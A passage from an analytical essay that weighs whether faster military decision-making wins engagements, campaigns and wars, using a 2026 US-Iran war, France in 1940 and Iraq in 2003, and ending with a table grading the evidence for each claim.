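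President Trump's goals had been more ambitious, ranging from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). About a month into the war, American sources thought a third of the missile arsenal was destroyed and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. By October, Western officials believed that Iran was well stocked again and had rebuilt missile and drone factories (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*). The White House disputed this. Iran also still had its uranium when Ben-Yishai wrote.

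The fighting did not end either. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two diplomatic efforts had produced only temporary pauses. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December talks were stalled, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz. The opening strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him.

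Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. This gives too little credit to the missile strikes, which did a great deal of damage, but it is fair if the goals had to be met in full. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, went further in July and described Iran as "dictating the terms of the peace".

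*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Faster targeting could add little by then, because the hard part was finding targets whose destruction would make Iran give in.

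Speed may still have been useful in the campaign. A slower campaign might have let more launchers escape and lost more aircraft, and bombing alone may have been unable to achieve Trump's aims at any pace. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also suggests that bombing alone may not have been enough. It opened with a lower rate of strikes but removed the government because troops occupied the capital.

### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

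| Claim | Evidence for it | Main reason for doubt | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed decides some engagements | Missile defence, the Link 16 trial, surprise in the 73 Easting model | Faster forces often have better information too | Strong |
| Speed wins campaigns | France in 1940, Kharkiv in 2022 | The losers were badly placed or unprepared | Moderate, against such opponents |
| Speed wins wars | France's surrender in 1940 | Iraq after 2003, Iran in 2026 | Weak |

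The evidence that faster decisions win is weaker for wars than for engagements because more people have time to respond. A ship's crew cannot redesign its defences in 29 seconds, but a government at war can move its factories, find new suppliers or refuse to make peace. Germany defeated France in six weeks but lost the war because Britain fought on and Germany then attacked the Soviet Union, which survived its early defeats.

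Boyd's followers could reply that Iran's leaders had the better strategic loop because they understood how much fighting American voters would tolerate. That may be true, but it explains Iran's success by better judgement rather than faster decisions. It also has the same weakness as the attempts to rescue Boyd's account of the Korean kill ratios, since both rely on knowing who did well to identify the better loop.

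A speed advantage can also be real but brief. Davis reports that in Ukraine each side has often countered the other's new drones or jamming in less than 12 weeks. For example, some units switched to drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot stop. Faster software will probably provoke similar responses, such as better decoys or faster enemy software.

Twelve weeks was long enough to defeat France in 1940 or to take Baghdad in 2003. A government that can finish a war that quickly may gain a great deal from a temporary lead, but it has to judge correctly beforehand that the war will be short. Cooper said the United States had met its military objectives in 40 days, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes eight months after those 40 days ended.
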